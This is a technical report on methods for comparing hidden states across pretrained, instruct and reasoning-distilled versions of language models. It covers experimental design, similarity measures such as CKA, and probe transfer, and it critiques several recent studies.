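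A researcher can give each model its own template, give both models plain text, or use one template for both. Using each model's own template shows how it works in the format its developer intended, but the inputs differ. Plain text gives both models identical tokens, but in a format that neither saw in post-training. A single template also gives identical tokens if both tokenizers treat its markers alike, but one model reads markers it was never trained on. It seems best to run both models with their own templates and again with plain text, and to trust a difference that appears in both conditions. Comparing the instruct model's hidden states with and without its template shows how large a difference the format alone can cause.

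### Shared text and own text

The same problem gets worse once the models generate text. A researcher can record both models' hidden states on *shared text*, where each reads the same tokens, or on each model's *own text*, which that model wrote.

Running both models on the same text shows whether training changed how the model represents a given passage. The tokens are identical, so any difference beyond rounding error comes from the weights. Running each model on text it wrote itself shows how the hidden states differ when each works in its usual way, but that difference also includes the effects of everything the two texts say differently. Training is partly responsible for those effects too, since it changed what the model writes. But it would be a mistake to describe a hidden-state difference measured this way as a change in how the model represents the same reasoning.

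Comparing models on text they generate themselves works only if their outputs are comparable. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to compare the pretrained and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B using the numbered steps in their solutions. With three worked examples in the prompt, the pretrained model solved 76% of a sample from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but none of its replies had the three steps that the method needed. They dropped the comparison because it would have mixed the effect of instruction tuning with that of format.

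It also raises the question of which positions to compare, because the second step of one solution may set up the problem while the second step of another does the main calculation. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* matches steps by relative progress instead. Step $j$ of a solution with $L$ steps goes to phase

$$b = 1 + \text{round}\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{\max(L-1,\,1)}\right),$$

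where $K$ is the number of phases. With five phases, step 2 of 3 and step 5 of 9 both go to phase 3. The paper uses this to compare solutions by the same model. Between two models the match is looser, because halfway through its trace a distilled model may be rechecking a finished answer while the instruct model is still calculating.

The output budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may write, can distort the comparison in a similar way. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, the sample code for a copy of the distilled 8B Llama stops after 40 new tokens, which is enough to test an installation but far too short for a reasoning trace. When the budget cuts off a trace, the grader finds no answer and marks the problem wrong, and the "final" hidden state comes from the middle of the reasoning. Giving both models the same limit is still unfair if it cuts off only the distilled model's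 traces.

To give both models the same text, the researcher has to place one model's reply in the other's prompt unchanged. Some chat templates for reasoning models interfere by deleting the reasoning trace from earlier replies. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes patched training templates that are "prefix-preserving", meaning that extending a conversation leaves its earlier tokens unchanged. A simpler safeguard is to build the list of token IDs once and feed it to both models.

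### Crossing the two models with the two texts

Shared text and own text are parts of one design, in which each model reads both its own replies and the other's. Let $m(w,t)$ be a measurement on the model with weights $w$ as it reads text $t$. Capital letters denote the weights ($I$ for instruct, $D$ for distilled), and the matching lowercase letters denote the text each model wrote. The numbers in this table are invented accuracies for a probe that reads the correct answer from the hidden states.

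| | Reads the instruct model's text | Reads the distilled model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct weights | 62% | 80% |
| Distilled weights | 64% | 88% |

The own-text comparison takes the two cells on the diagonal and finds a gap of 88 − 62 = 26 points. To split this gap, average the effect of changing the text over both sets of weights, and the effect of changing the weights over both texts:

$$\text{text} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m(I,d) - m(I,i)) + (m(D,d) - m(D,i))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(18 + 24) = 21,$$

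$$\text{weights} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m(D,i) - m(I,i)) + (m(D,d) - m(I,d))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 8) = 5.$$

The two effects always add up to the own-text gap. The interaction measures how far the effect of the weights depends on the text:

$$m(D,d) - m(I,d) - m(D,i) + m(I,i) = 88 - 80 - 64 + 62 = 6.$$

In this example, most of the gap comes from the text the distilled model wrote. Replacing the instruct model's weights with the distilled model's adds 2 points on the instruct model's text and 8 on the distilled model's text. A researcher who ran each model only on its own text would report a gap of 26 points, and one who ran both on the instruct model's text would report 2. Both figures are correct, but the 26 points include the effect of the different text.

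All four cells are necessary. Suppose nobody had measured the distilled model on the instruct model's text. If that cell were 80% instead of 64%, the average effects of text and weights would both be 13 points and the interaction would be −10. The other three cells would be the same, so we couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The interaction should be interpreted with care, because a model may simply process its own style of writing better than other styles. A third text that neither model wrote, such as a human solution, helps check this. All cells should use the same questions. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, because replies to the same question are not independent.

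### Evidence from Qwen2.5 and Llama

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, filled in part of this design. They studied seven Qwen2.5-7B checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Parent | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | General pretraining |
| Math | Base | Further pretraining on mathematics |
| Instruct | Base | Instruction tuning |
| Math-Instruct | Math | Instruction tuning |
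| R1Distill | Math | DeepSeek's distillation |
| OpenR1 | Math-Instruct | Distillation from R1 by the Open R1 project |
| SimpleRL | Math | RL alone |

OpenR1 and Math-Instruct are a child and its parent, an arrangement that DeepSeek's own releases offer only at 70B.

They tested whether a probe could find the correct answer in the last token's hidden state at the final layer. The tasks were zebra puzzles (working out who lives in which house), chains of syllogisms, the MATH problem set and, as a control that needs little reasoning, factual questions from HaluEval. There were 16 tests in total, counting true/false and multiple-choice versions and several levels of difficulty. The probe inputs had no chat template, so templates can't explain the results measured before generation.

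Their probe combines a linear classifier with trained embeddings for the special tokens that pose the question and a small trained update to the embedding layer. Such a probe might learn the task without help from the model, so they also tested it on a network with random weights. On true/false zebra puzzles, it scored 51% to 54% with the random network, close to guessing, and 60% to 81% with the pretrained model. They report that the random network stays near guessing in general, but on multiple-choice syllogisms it reached 57% at the easiest level, where guessing would give 25%. The pretrained model scored 100% on that test, so its weights clearly contribute, but the probe's own training accounts for some of the accuracy.

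Before the models wrote anything, post-training had made little difference to how well the probe performed. For six of the 16 tests, the table gives the largest gain over Base among the other six checkpoints, in percentage points.

| Test | Gain in probe accuracy | Gain in accuracy of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, true/false, medium | 5.30 | 25.75 |
| Zebra puzzles, multiple choice, hard | 2.95 | 12.75 |
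| Syllogisms, true/false, hard | 3.56 | 19.96 |
| MATH, true/false | 10.75 | 49.05 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 12.05 | 54.25 |
| HaluEval, true/false | 2.42 | 10.81 |

The probe gained more than 5 points in only three tests, and its gain was always less than a quarter of the gain in written answers. Part of this difference arose because the pretrained model already scored 100% in four syllogism tests, which left no room for a gain. Written answers can also improve because a model learns to reply in the required form. The larger gains on MATH need not come from reasoning training, since one of the six checkpoints had extra mathematical pretraining.

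Zhang and colleagues probed again after adding growing portions of each model's own response to the problem. Probe accuracy rose on the zebra puzzles and MATH, most of all for R1Distill and OpenR1. It stayed roughly level on HaluEval and fell on the syllogisms, where it had started near perfect. They kept only the first 5,120 tokens. DeepSeek's mathematics samples average 6,094, so the limit probably cut off many of the distilled models' responses.

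They also checked whether the probe's confidence in the correct answer predicted whether the model would write that answer. They used the AUC, the probability that a correctly answered problem gets a higher confidence than a wrongly answered one, where 0.5 is chance. On true/false MATH, the AUC rose from 0.59 before writing to 0.70 afterwards for Instruct, and from 0.57 to 0.90 for R1Distill. The hidden state at the end of the prompt therefore only weakly predicts whether the model will succeed.

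#### The counterfactual tests

If each model reads only its own text, we can't tell whether the rise came from the text, the weights or the extra computation that more tokens allow. Zhang and colleagues therefore had Instruct read responses written by Base, by R1Distill and by Instruct itself. As controls, they replaced Instruct's own response with a row of dots of the same length, equally long reasoning about an unrelated decryption task, or up to five repetitions of the problem. They chose one syllogism test, on which Instruct's accuracy had fallen, one zebra test, on which it had fluctuated, and one MATH test, on which it had risen.

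None of the controls improved probe accuracy, so extra computation alone did not cause the improvement. When Instruct read another model's text, its probe accuracy followed that model's curve more closely than Instruct's own. In a separate test, probe accuracy for Base was higher when it read responses by the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 than when it read its own. The paper concludes that probe accuracy depends mainly on the meaning of the generated text and little on differences in parameters.

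The evidence for the role of the text is good, but the claim about parameters is less secure. R1Distill was never run on another model's text, so the fourth cell of the two-by-two design is missing, and the invented example shows how much that cell can matter. The results are also presented as curves, with no numerical estimate of either effect. A response may state the answer outright, and a probe can then succeed by reading it off, whichever model processes the text. Because each condition had its own probes, the results show that the answer is readable from both models' hidden states but not that the hidden states are alike.

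They repeated the probing on four Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints (the pretrained model and its instruct, distilled and RL versions), including the sibling pair that opened this report. Across seven tests, the largest probe gains before generation ranged from 0.6 to 5.3 points, compared with 14 to 57 points for written answers. During generation, the distilled model again showed the steepest rise and the highest final accuracy on the zebra and MATH tests. The replication did not include the counterfactual tests, so it does not show how much of the difference within the Llama pair comes from the text and how much from the weights.

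### How to spot a badly prompted model

Jia and Mu show what can happen when a distilled model is tested with a procedure built for instruct models. They tested how strongly a written solution determines the final answer. They took solutions with correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They mainly found that models follow the error more often on harder tasks. When they altered numbers, for instance, Gemma-2-9B-IT gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. The table compares three models on GSM8K, on the exam questions of MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

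| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K before any change | Error followed, GSM8K | Error followed, MMLU | Error followed, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 86.5% | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.3% | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The distilled model follows errors much less often than Llama, and Jia and Mu attribute this to RL training that taught it to verify its own work. However, this checkpoint had no RL stage. Its accuracy on GSM8K is also suspiciously low, at 38.5% compared with the public score of about 85% that they give.

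They noticed the gap and tried three prompt formats on 100 questions, including DeepSeek's recommended one. Accuracy was between 38% and 44% with all three, so the wording of the prompt was probably not the cause. They blame greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. That is plausible, because DeepSeek recommends a temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing tokens) of 0.6 to prevent endless repetition. But all three runs used greedy decoding, so they could not test this explanation. A short output budget could also have produced the same score. If the model solved 85% of the problems it finished, cutting off 55% of its replies would give a score of 0.85 × 0.45, or about 38%.

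The low accuracy also affects the rest of the study because Jia and Mu kept only problems that the model had answered correctly. The problems kept for the distilled model are those it solved despite a poor setup, so they may be easier or need shorter traces.

The position of the error also differs. In the distilled model's text, the altered numbered steps come after the reasoning trace. If the intact trace stayed in the context, as the procedure implies, the distilled model could look up the right answer there, whereas Llama had no trace. This could explain why the distilled model follows fewer errors, even if it has no special habit of checking its work.

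The automatic grading rule also mishandled BBH answers that were words or option letters. Two annotators checked 35 BBH continuations that the rule had marked as following the error and judged that 40% had recovered the correct answer. In one GSM8K experiment on Llama, 97.7% of the continuations were empty, because the inserted sentence asserted an answer and the model treated this as the end of its reply. Jia and Mu counted these as following the error but excluded them from their headline results.

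### Checks before measuring hidden states

Most of these problems would show up in a few hours of testing, before anyone trains a probe.

- Print both prompts as token numbers. Confirm that the question gives the same numbers in each, and mark the position to be read.
- Run each model on a public benchmark with its developer's settings, and compare the result with the published score. On 200 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a score of 81% is unremarkable and one of 38.5% means that something is wrong.
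- Count, separately for each model, the replies that reach the output limit, skip the reasoning trace or yield no answer. Raise the limit until few replies reach it.
- Grade about 50 replies from each model by hand, including some that the grader marked wrong.
- Run one model twice on the same tokens, alone and in a batch with longer texts. The hidden states should agree up to rounding error. A larger difference points to a fault in padding or position numbering.
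- Fix the list of questions in advance. If the analysis needs correct answers, use the questions that both models solved, and report how many each model lost.

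## Measuring how far the hidden states moved

Running two models on the same tokens produces two vectors for every token at every layer, one from each model, and a researcher must then measure how much they differ. The common measures can give completely different results for the same pair of models, because each is insensitive to a different kind of change.

### The measures

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the hidden states of two models at one layer for the same $N$ tokens. Each matrix has one row per token and one column for each of the $D$ dimensions, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the rows for token $i$.

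*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of the two vectors for a token. Researchers usually average it over tokens.

$$\cos(x_i,y_i)=\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. *Normalised distance* takes length into account:

$$d(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y-X\|_F}{\|X\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Both measures compare dimension 17 with dimension 17, so they make sense only for models with a common ancestor.

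Cosine similarity can make a large change look small. The distance between two vectors of equal length is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ times that length, so a cosine of 0.97 means a shift of about a quarter of the vector's length, and 0.81 means more than 60%.

*Procrustes alignment* rotates one set of hidden states as closely as possible onto the other and measures what is left:

$$d_P(X,Y)=\min_{O^\top O=I}\frac{\|XO-Y\|_F}{\|X\|_F}.$$

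The best rotation comes from the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$, which gives $O=UV^\top$. The matrix $O$ is informative in itself. If it only reorders dimensions, each row has a single non-zero entry, and if it mixes them, the rows fill up. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, turn this into a score, the inverse row entropy:

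$$H_{\text{inv}}=1+\frac{1}{D\log D}\sum_{i,j}O_{ij}^2\log O_{ij}^2.$$

The score is 1 when every dimension maps to exactly one other and 0 when each spreads evenly over all of them.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience and never compares one model's vectors with the other's. It computes the distance between every pair of tokens within each model, then correlates the two lists of distances:

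$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\text{corr}\big(\|x_i-x_j\|,\ \|y_i-y_j\|\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

Many studies use another measure of dissimilarity, or correlate ranks instead of values.

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also compares how the tokens lie relative to each other. After subtracting each column's mean,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

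CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating $X$ and multiplying it by a constant $c$ doesn't change CKA, because the numerator and denominator both scale by $c^2$.

### Two small examples

Suppose the first model gives four tokens the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the second model rotates all four by 90 degrees. Each token's new vector is perpendicular to its old one, so every cosine is 0. For CKA, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both equal $2I$, with norm $\sqrt{8}$, and $Y^\top X$ is twice a rotation matrix, with squared norm 8, so CKA is $8/(\sqrt{8}\cdot\sqrt{8})=1$.

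Rotating a model's hidden states doesn't change CKA, but it does change the model's output unless the weights that read those states rotate with them. Two models fine-tuned from one parent could therefore have a CKA of 1 and still differ in a way that affects their outputs.

In the second example, the first model has two independent features. One takes the values ±10 (variance 100) and the other ±1 (variance 1). The second model keeps the large feature and replaces the small one with an unrelated feature, also ±1. Dividing by $N$, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both have 100 and 1 on the diagonal, while $Y^\top X$ has 100 and 0. This gives

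$$\text{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+1^2}\approx 0.9999.$$

The small feature might have encoded whether the last step of a calculation was wrong. A probe for it would be perfectly accurate on the first model and no better than chance on the second.

| Measure | Rotated points | Replaced feature | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.99 | Vector length |
| Normalised distance | 1.41 | 0.14 | The direction of the change |
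| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0.14 | Rotations and reflections |
| RSA | 1 | 0.99 | Rotations, uniform scaling, and any shift common to all tokens |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.9999 | The same as RSA |

CKA is least sensitive to the replaced feature because it weights features by the square of their variance. The small feature has a hundredth of the large one's variance, so it gets a ten-thousandth of the weight.

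### How CKA can mislead

Chan and colleagues use CKA but warn against reading too much into it. They cite Davari and co-authors (2023) and Hayne and co-authors (2024) for the finding that in high dimensions one can manipulate CKA without changing much of what a network does. They also cite Harvey and co-authors (2025), who showed that CKA reflects the average agreement between the best linear readouts over many possible tasks. That fits the second example, since a high average can include a complete failure on one task.

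Too few tokens can also inflate CKA. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent random noise, the formula above gives roughly $D/(N+D)$. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so with one token from each of 100 prompts, CKA would be about 0.98 for two unrelated sets of vectors. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes the bias smaller. A researcher can measure the bias by pairing each row of $X$ with a random row of $Y$ and recomputing CKA. The result should be near 0.

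A single extreme token can have the same effect. Transformers often give the first token of a text a much longer hidden state than the rest. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, one has a hidden state 100 times as long as the others and pointing the same way in both models, while the other 999 hidden states are unrelated noise in 100 dimensions. CKA is then about 0.998 with that token and about 0.09 without it. It seems wise to leave out the first token, or at least to report the result with and without it.

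### The noise floor

A cosine of 0.81 or a CKA of 0.9 means little without a noise floor, which a researcher can estimate in several ways.

- **Another seed.** The difference between two runs on the same data is due to chance alone.
- **Unrelated data.** Fine-tune the same parent on something else, with the same number of updates and the same learning rate. This gives the distance that any training of that size would produce.
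- **A split of the prompts.** Compute the measure separately on two halves of the prompts. The gap between the halves estimates the sampling error, but it contains no information about training.

The fine-tune on unrelated data is the most relevant for attribution, but it only works if it had as much training as the distilled model. If each update moves the weights a distance $\eta$, then $n$ updates move them about $\eta\sqrt{n}$ when the directions are unrelated and $\eta n$ when they are all the same. DeepSeek's distilled models went through tens of thousands of updates, so comparing them with a lightly fine-tuned model would probably show a large difference even if reasoning had nothing to do with it.

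### Supervised fine-tuning and RL

Chan and colleagues tested whether reasoning models make better starting points for embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search or classification. They used the same recipe to turn four RL-trained models and their parents into embedding models. On a multilingual benchmark, the average differences within the pairs ranged from −0.19 to +0.06 points. In the one pair they classed as supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B scored 12 points below its pretrained parent, although it did slightly better on code and on retrieval that needs reasoning.

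To explain this, they compared the hidden states of three 1.5B models. DeepSeek distilled R1 into the first, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and NVIDIA then trained the distilled model with an unusually long run of RL. Each comparison is between a model and the one it was trained from. All three models read the same text, Qwen3-32B's correct solutions to hard competition problems.

CKA fell sharply after distillation and stayed high after RL, though the paper shows this in heatmaps without summary figures. The tokens' nearest neighbours changed too. For each token, the paper found the five most similar tokens within each model, then divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number of distinct tokens across the two sets. The average was 0.052 for distillation, equivalent to sharing about half a neighbour out of five, and 0.455 for RL, or about three out of five.

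They conclude that supervised fine-tuning restructures the hidden states while RL preserves their global geometry. Their inverse row entropies, which cover seven RL pairs, complicate this conclusion. The table shows five of the eight pairs, on the mathematical solutions and the MMLU-Pro exam questions.

| Parent and child | Training | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | distillation | 0.11 | 0.22 |
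| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | prolonged RL | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, Polaris-4B-Preview | RL | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Polaris-7B-Preview | RL | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo | RL | 0.95 | 1.00 |

On mathematical text, the prolonged RL run mixed the dimensions almost as thoroughly as distillation did. The scores of the seven RL pairs on this text range from 0.16 to 0.99, and the broad type of training they share cannot explain that spread. Chan and colleagues attribute the lowest score to the length of the run. This is plausible, but the pairs also differ in size, algorithm and data. The same RL model scores 0.83 on MMLU-Pro, so most of its drift appeared only on mathematical text.

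The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is more limited because DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model is the only supervised case in this part of the study. DeepSeek trained it with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the highest of its six distilled models, whereas RL runs typically use rates near 10⁻⁶. This distillation run changed the hidden states much more than these RL runs did. A difference in kind between the two methods is also plausible, since RL trains a model on text to which it already assigns fairly high probability, but showing this would take a supervised run that matches the RL runs in the number and size of updates.

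Chan and colleagues also report no noise floor for their claim about local geometry. After both the distilled model and its RL child were trained into embedding models, their overlap for five neighbours was 0.451, almost the same as before that training. Chan and colleagues therefore call the local changes "irreversible". But training an embedding model also rearranges neighbours, and two runs from the same parent with different seeds might overlap no more than this. Chan and colleagues could have checked this with the three seeds they had trained for the benchmarks.

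### Instruct and distilled models against a shared parent

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with its instruct model, a reasoning model and DeepSeek's distilled model. The instruct and distilled models were both trained from this pretrained model, so the study measures each against their common parent. The researchers do not name the reasoning model, so its parent is uncertain.

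The text consisted of 100 medical procedure codes, each written as a question ("What is the description of the medical code 87.15 in ICD9PROC?") and as a statement that gives the answer. The measure was the cosine similarity, at each of the 64 layers, between the last token's hidden state and its hidden state in the pretrained model.

| Model and text | Layers 1–21 | Layers 22–43 | Layers 44–64 | All layers |
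|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, questions | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.938 | 0.966 |
| Instruct, statements | 0.994 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning, questions | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.923 | 0.950 |
| Reasoning, statements | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.961 |
| Distilled, questions | 0.911 | 0.718 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Distilled, statements | 0.955 | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.892 |

The distilled model moved much further from the parent than the instruct model did, especially in the middle layers. Its lowest cosine on questions is 0.634, at layer 36. The instruct model's lowest is 0.729, at layer 64, the last layer, where the hidden state directly determines the next token. A researcher who looked only at the last layer would miss where the two models differ most.

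These figures do not include the cosine between the siblings. If the two shifts were unrelated, that cosine would be about 0.966 × 0.808 = 0.78 on questions, and nearly all of the distance between the siblings would come from the distilled model.

In all three models, hidden states moved more for questions than for statements. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues take this to mean that post-training changes how a model processes questions but leaves its stored facts intact. Another explanation is that the model is expected to reply after a question mark but not after a statement. Post-training teaches a model to reply, so we would expect its hidden states to change more at the question mark, whether or not its knowledge changed. Comparing questions with other texts that call for a reply, such as commands, would help distinguish between these explanations.

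They also write that the distilled model's divergence mirrors its poorer recall of facts. Their accuracy figures don't support this well. On the medical codes, the distilled model answered 37.5% of direct questions correctly, almost the same as the instruct model (37.9%) and well above the pretrained model (22.1%), whose divergence is zero by definition. On PopQA, a test of facts about people, places and works, the distilled model scored higher than the instruct model (33.2% against 30.2%).

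The instruct model gives a rough baseline for how far post-training in general moves the hidden states, and the distilled model's hidden states clearly moved further. But Qwen and DeepSeek did not match their data, learning rates or numbers of updates, so the gap cannot be attributed to reasoning. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between released variants are observational and do not isolate the effect of RL. Such comparisons do not isolate the effect of distillation either.

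### Step geometry in Llama 3.1 8B

Despite these results, Sun and colleagues concluded that hidden states in the pretrained, instruct and distilled versions of Llama 3.1 8B largely share the same structure. They asked each model to solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and recorded the hidden state just before each "Step" marker. For each step number, they trained a probe on each model's hidden states to tell that step from the others, then applied it to the other two models. At the best layer, accuracy was above 0.90 for nearly all pairs of models. They also concluded that distillation mainly changes how early in the network a probe can detect that the final answer is near.

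The averages over all layers are less impressive. The table shows the range across the six ways of moving a probe from one model to another.

| Hidden state taken before | Average transfer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Step 2 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Step 3 | 0.80–0.92 |
| Step 4 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Step 5 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Final answer | 0.78–0.92 |

Sun and colleagues describe these averages as mostly above 0.90, but only 17 of the 36 are. Step 1 is also an easy case because it comes right after the prompt, where the preceding tokens are nearly the same for every problem.

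For the later steps, we need to know what a useless probe would score. The instruct model writes an average of 4.5 steps per problem and then an answer, and each step number occurs at most once per solution. A probe that always answered "not step 5" would therefore be right about 80% of the time. In another test, Sun and colleagues got 0.59 from probes trained on shuffled labels, but this baseline is too low. They weighted the rare and common classes equally, which makes a probe with nothing to learn answer "yes" far too often. An average of 0.85 may still reflect a good probe, since the same weighting lowers its accuracy somewhat. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would show whether it does.

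The evidence for shared structure is therefore good for the early steps and at the best layers, but weaker for steps 3 to 5. Each model also processed its own solutions, which differed in wording and length, averaging 6.9 steps for the distilled model and 6.6 for the pretrained model.

### Why the results are compatible

Sun and colleagues also showed that hidden states can move a long way while a probe keeps working. They compared the instruct model's hidden states under a prompt with no format instructions to those under the numbered format. The weights were identical, but the average cosine was only about 0.41 and CKA about 0.48. Probes trained on the numbered format still reached between 0.83 and 0.93 at their best layers. Changing the format in one model thus produced a lower cosine than distillation did in the 32B Qwen model, where all the models read the same text.

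A probe needs only one direction to survive, whereas a cosine depends on the whole vector. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector $s$ to every hidden state, perpendicular to $x$ and three quarters as long. The cosine falls to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.75^2}}=0.8,$$

close to the distilled Qwen model's score on questions. CKA stays at exactly 1, because it subtracts the mean before comparing. A probe whose direction is perpendicular to $s$ gives the same answers as before. The 100 medical questions all end with the same few words, so much of the shift measured there could be of this kind.

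A constant shift can't account for everything, since CKA also fell in the distilled 1.5B model. But that model's parent was a specialised mathematics model and the text was long competition solutions, whereas the Llama models solved short school problems. The studies also measured different properties of the hidden states, so the distilled models could have moved far from their parents, even in overall geometry, and still encode the step count along much the same directions.

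### Traces of the training data

A constant shift may carry information about what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts, took the difference between their hidden states at a middle layer, and averaged the differences across texts separately for each of the first five tokens.

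They then translated these average differences into words with Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a model's computation and records which tokens become likely as a result. For a Qwen model trained on financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data. Adding the average difference to the hidden states also made the models write text resembling that data.

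They tested how much the hidden-state results reveal by giving them to an AI agent that did not know the training data. The agent identified the general topic of that data for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. Without the results, it identified the topic for 39%, even with up to 50 exchanges. An agent given results from comparing the fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model did about as well as the one scoring 91%, so ordinary chat training did not hide these differences.

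Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. A model trained only on examples about baking can lower its training loss by always representing baking a little. They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's hidden states along the average difference with the original model's component. This made all three models tested worse at predicting the training data, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

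This test needed its own baseline, because replacing any part of a hidden state might do some damage. Minder and colleagues used differences between the original model's hidden states at two random tokens. Random directions would have been too weak a baseline, since later layers barely use most of them. The baseline they chose had almost no effect in two of the models. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it did noticeable harm, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's hidden states more generally. Gemma 3 1B was also the one model whose predictions of ordinary text did not improve.

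The traces became much weaker when the training data was more varied. Adding one web text for every ten training examples reduced them substantially, and broad chat training left few or none. Reasoning distillation probably falls between narrow and broad training, because DeepSeek's samples are mostly mathematics and code but include some general text. Minder and colleagues did not test a distilled reasoning model, so we don't know whether one carries a readable trace of mathematics.

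It is cheap to check. Run the pretrained and distilled models on web text without any mathematics or code, and let $\delta_i=y_i-x_i$ be the difference at token $i$, with average $\bar\delta$. The share of the total shift that is the same for every token is

$$\frac{\|\bar\delta\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}.$$

If this share is large and $\bar\delta$ translates into words such as "equation" or "solve", much of the measured shift reflects the subject of the training data. If the words are more like "wait" or "okay", it probably reflects the style of R1's traces. In either case, the researcher can subtract $\bar\delta$ from the distilled model's hidden states and measure the remaining difference.

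## Testing whether a probe or steering direction carries over

The distance between two models' hidden states doesn't show whether a particular piece of information survived training, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers test this with probes and steering vectors, and often summarise the result as a "shared representation". That phrase can refer to any of three findings:

- **Readable in both.** A probe trained on each model's hidden states can detect the property.
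- **The probe transfers.** A probe trained on one model also works on the other.
- **The steering transfers.** Adding the same vector changes the behaviour of both models.

These findings need separate tests. Two models can encode the same information along different directions, and a model can encode information without using it.

### The three tests

The first step is to run both models on the same texts, labelled for whether they have a given property, and train a separate linear probe for each model. A linear probe computes a score $w\cdot h+b$ from the hidden state $h$ and classifies the text as having the property if the score is positive. If both probes are accurate on new texts, the property can be read from both models' hidden states.

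The next step is to apply each probe unchanged to the other model and compare its accuracy with that of the other model's own probe. A probe can fail to transfer merely because fine-tuning shifted the hidden states by a constant. Suppose a probe scores false statements at −1 and true ones at +1, and fine-tuning added the same vector $s$ to every hidden state. Every score then changes by $w\cdot s$. If $w\cdot s = 3$, the probe labels every statement true, and its accuracy drops to 50% when half the statements are true, although the direction $w$ separates them as well as before. Refitting only the threshold $b$ on the second model would restore the accuracy and so reveal the shift.

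The final test is to steer each model with its own vector and with the other's, which takes four sets of runs. If the instruct model's vector fails in the distilled model, we need to know whether the distilled model's own vector works there. If that fails too, the failure may have nothing to do with transfer.

A good probe can make a poor steering vector, because a probe gives most weight to the features that separate the classes most reliably, even if the classes differ little along them. Suppose two classes differ by 4 on one feature with variance 16, and by 0.4 on another, independent feature with variance 0.04. The difference between the class means is (4, 0.4). The best linear probe divides each difference by that feature's variance, which gives (0.25, 10). The cosine between these vectors is only 0.12, and steering along the probe direction would mostly change the second feature.

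### Controls for probes

The hidden states of an 8B Llama have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can usually fit any labels on a few hundred training items perfectly, and only its accuracy on new items is informative. Researchers estimate the chance level, which need not be 50%, by training the same probe on shuffled labels.

A control task tests whether a probe relies on memorised names. Each city in a set of statements gets a random label, which stays the same in training and test items. A probe can learn this task only by recognising the cities. If it scores nearly as well as on the real task, its score there may also come from recognising names.

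New test items from the same template can still share a format with the training items. A stricter test leaves a whole type of item out of training, for example by training on ten kinds of cognitive bias and testing on an eleventh. All versions of one question should stay on the same side of the train-test split.

### Truth and refusal in Llama 3.1

Du and colleagues used this stricter test to compare the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct model. They trained a probe on five of six sets of true and false statements and tested it on the sixth. The probe direction was the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements, and they also used it for steering.

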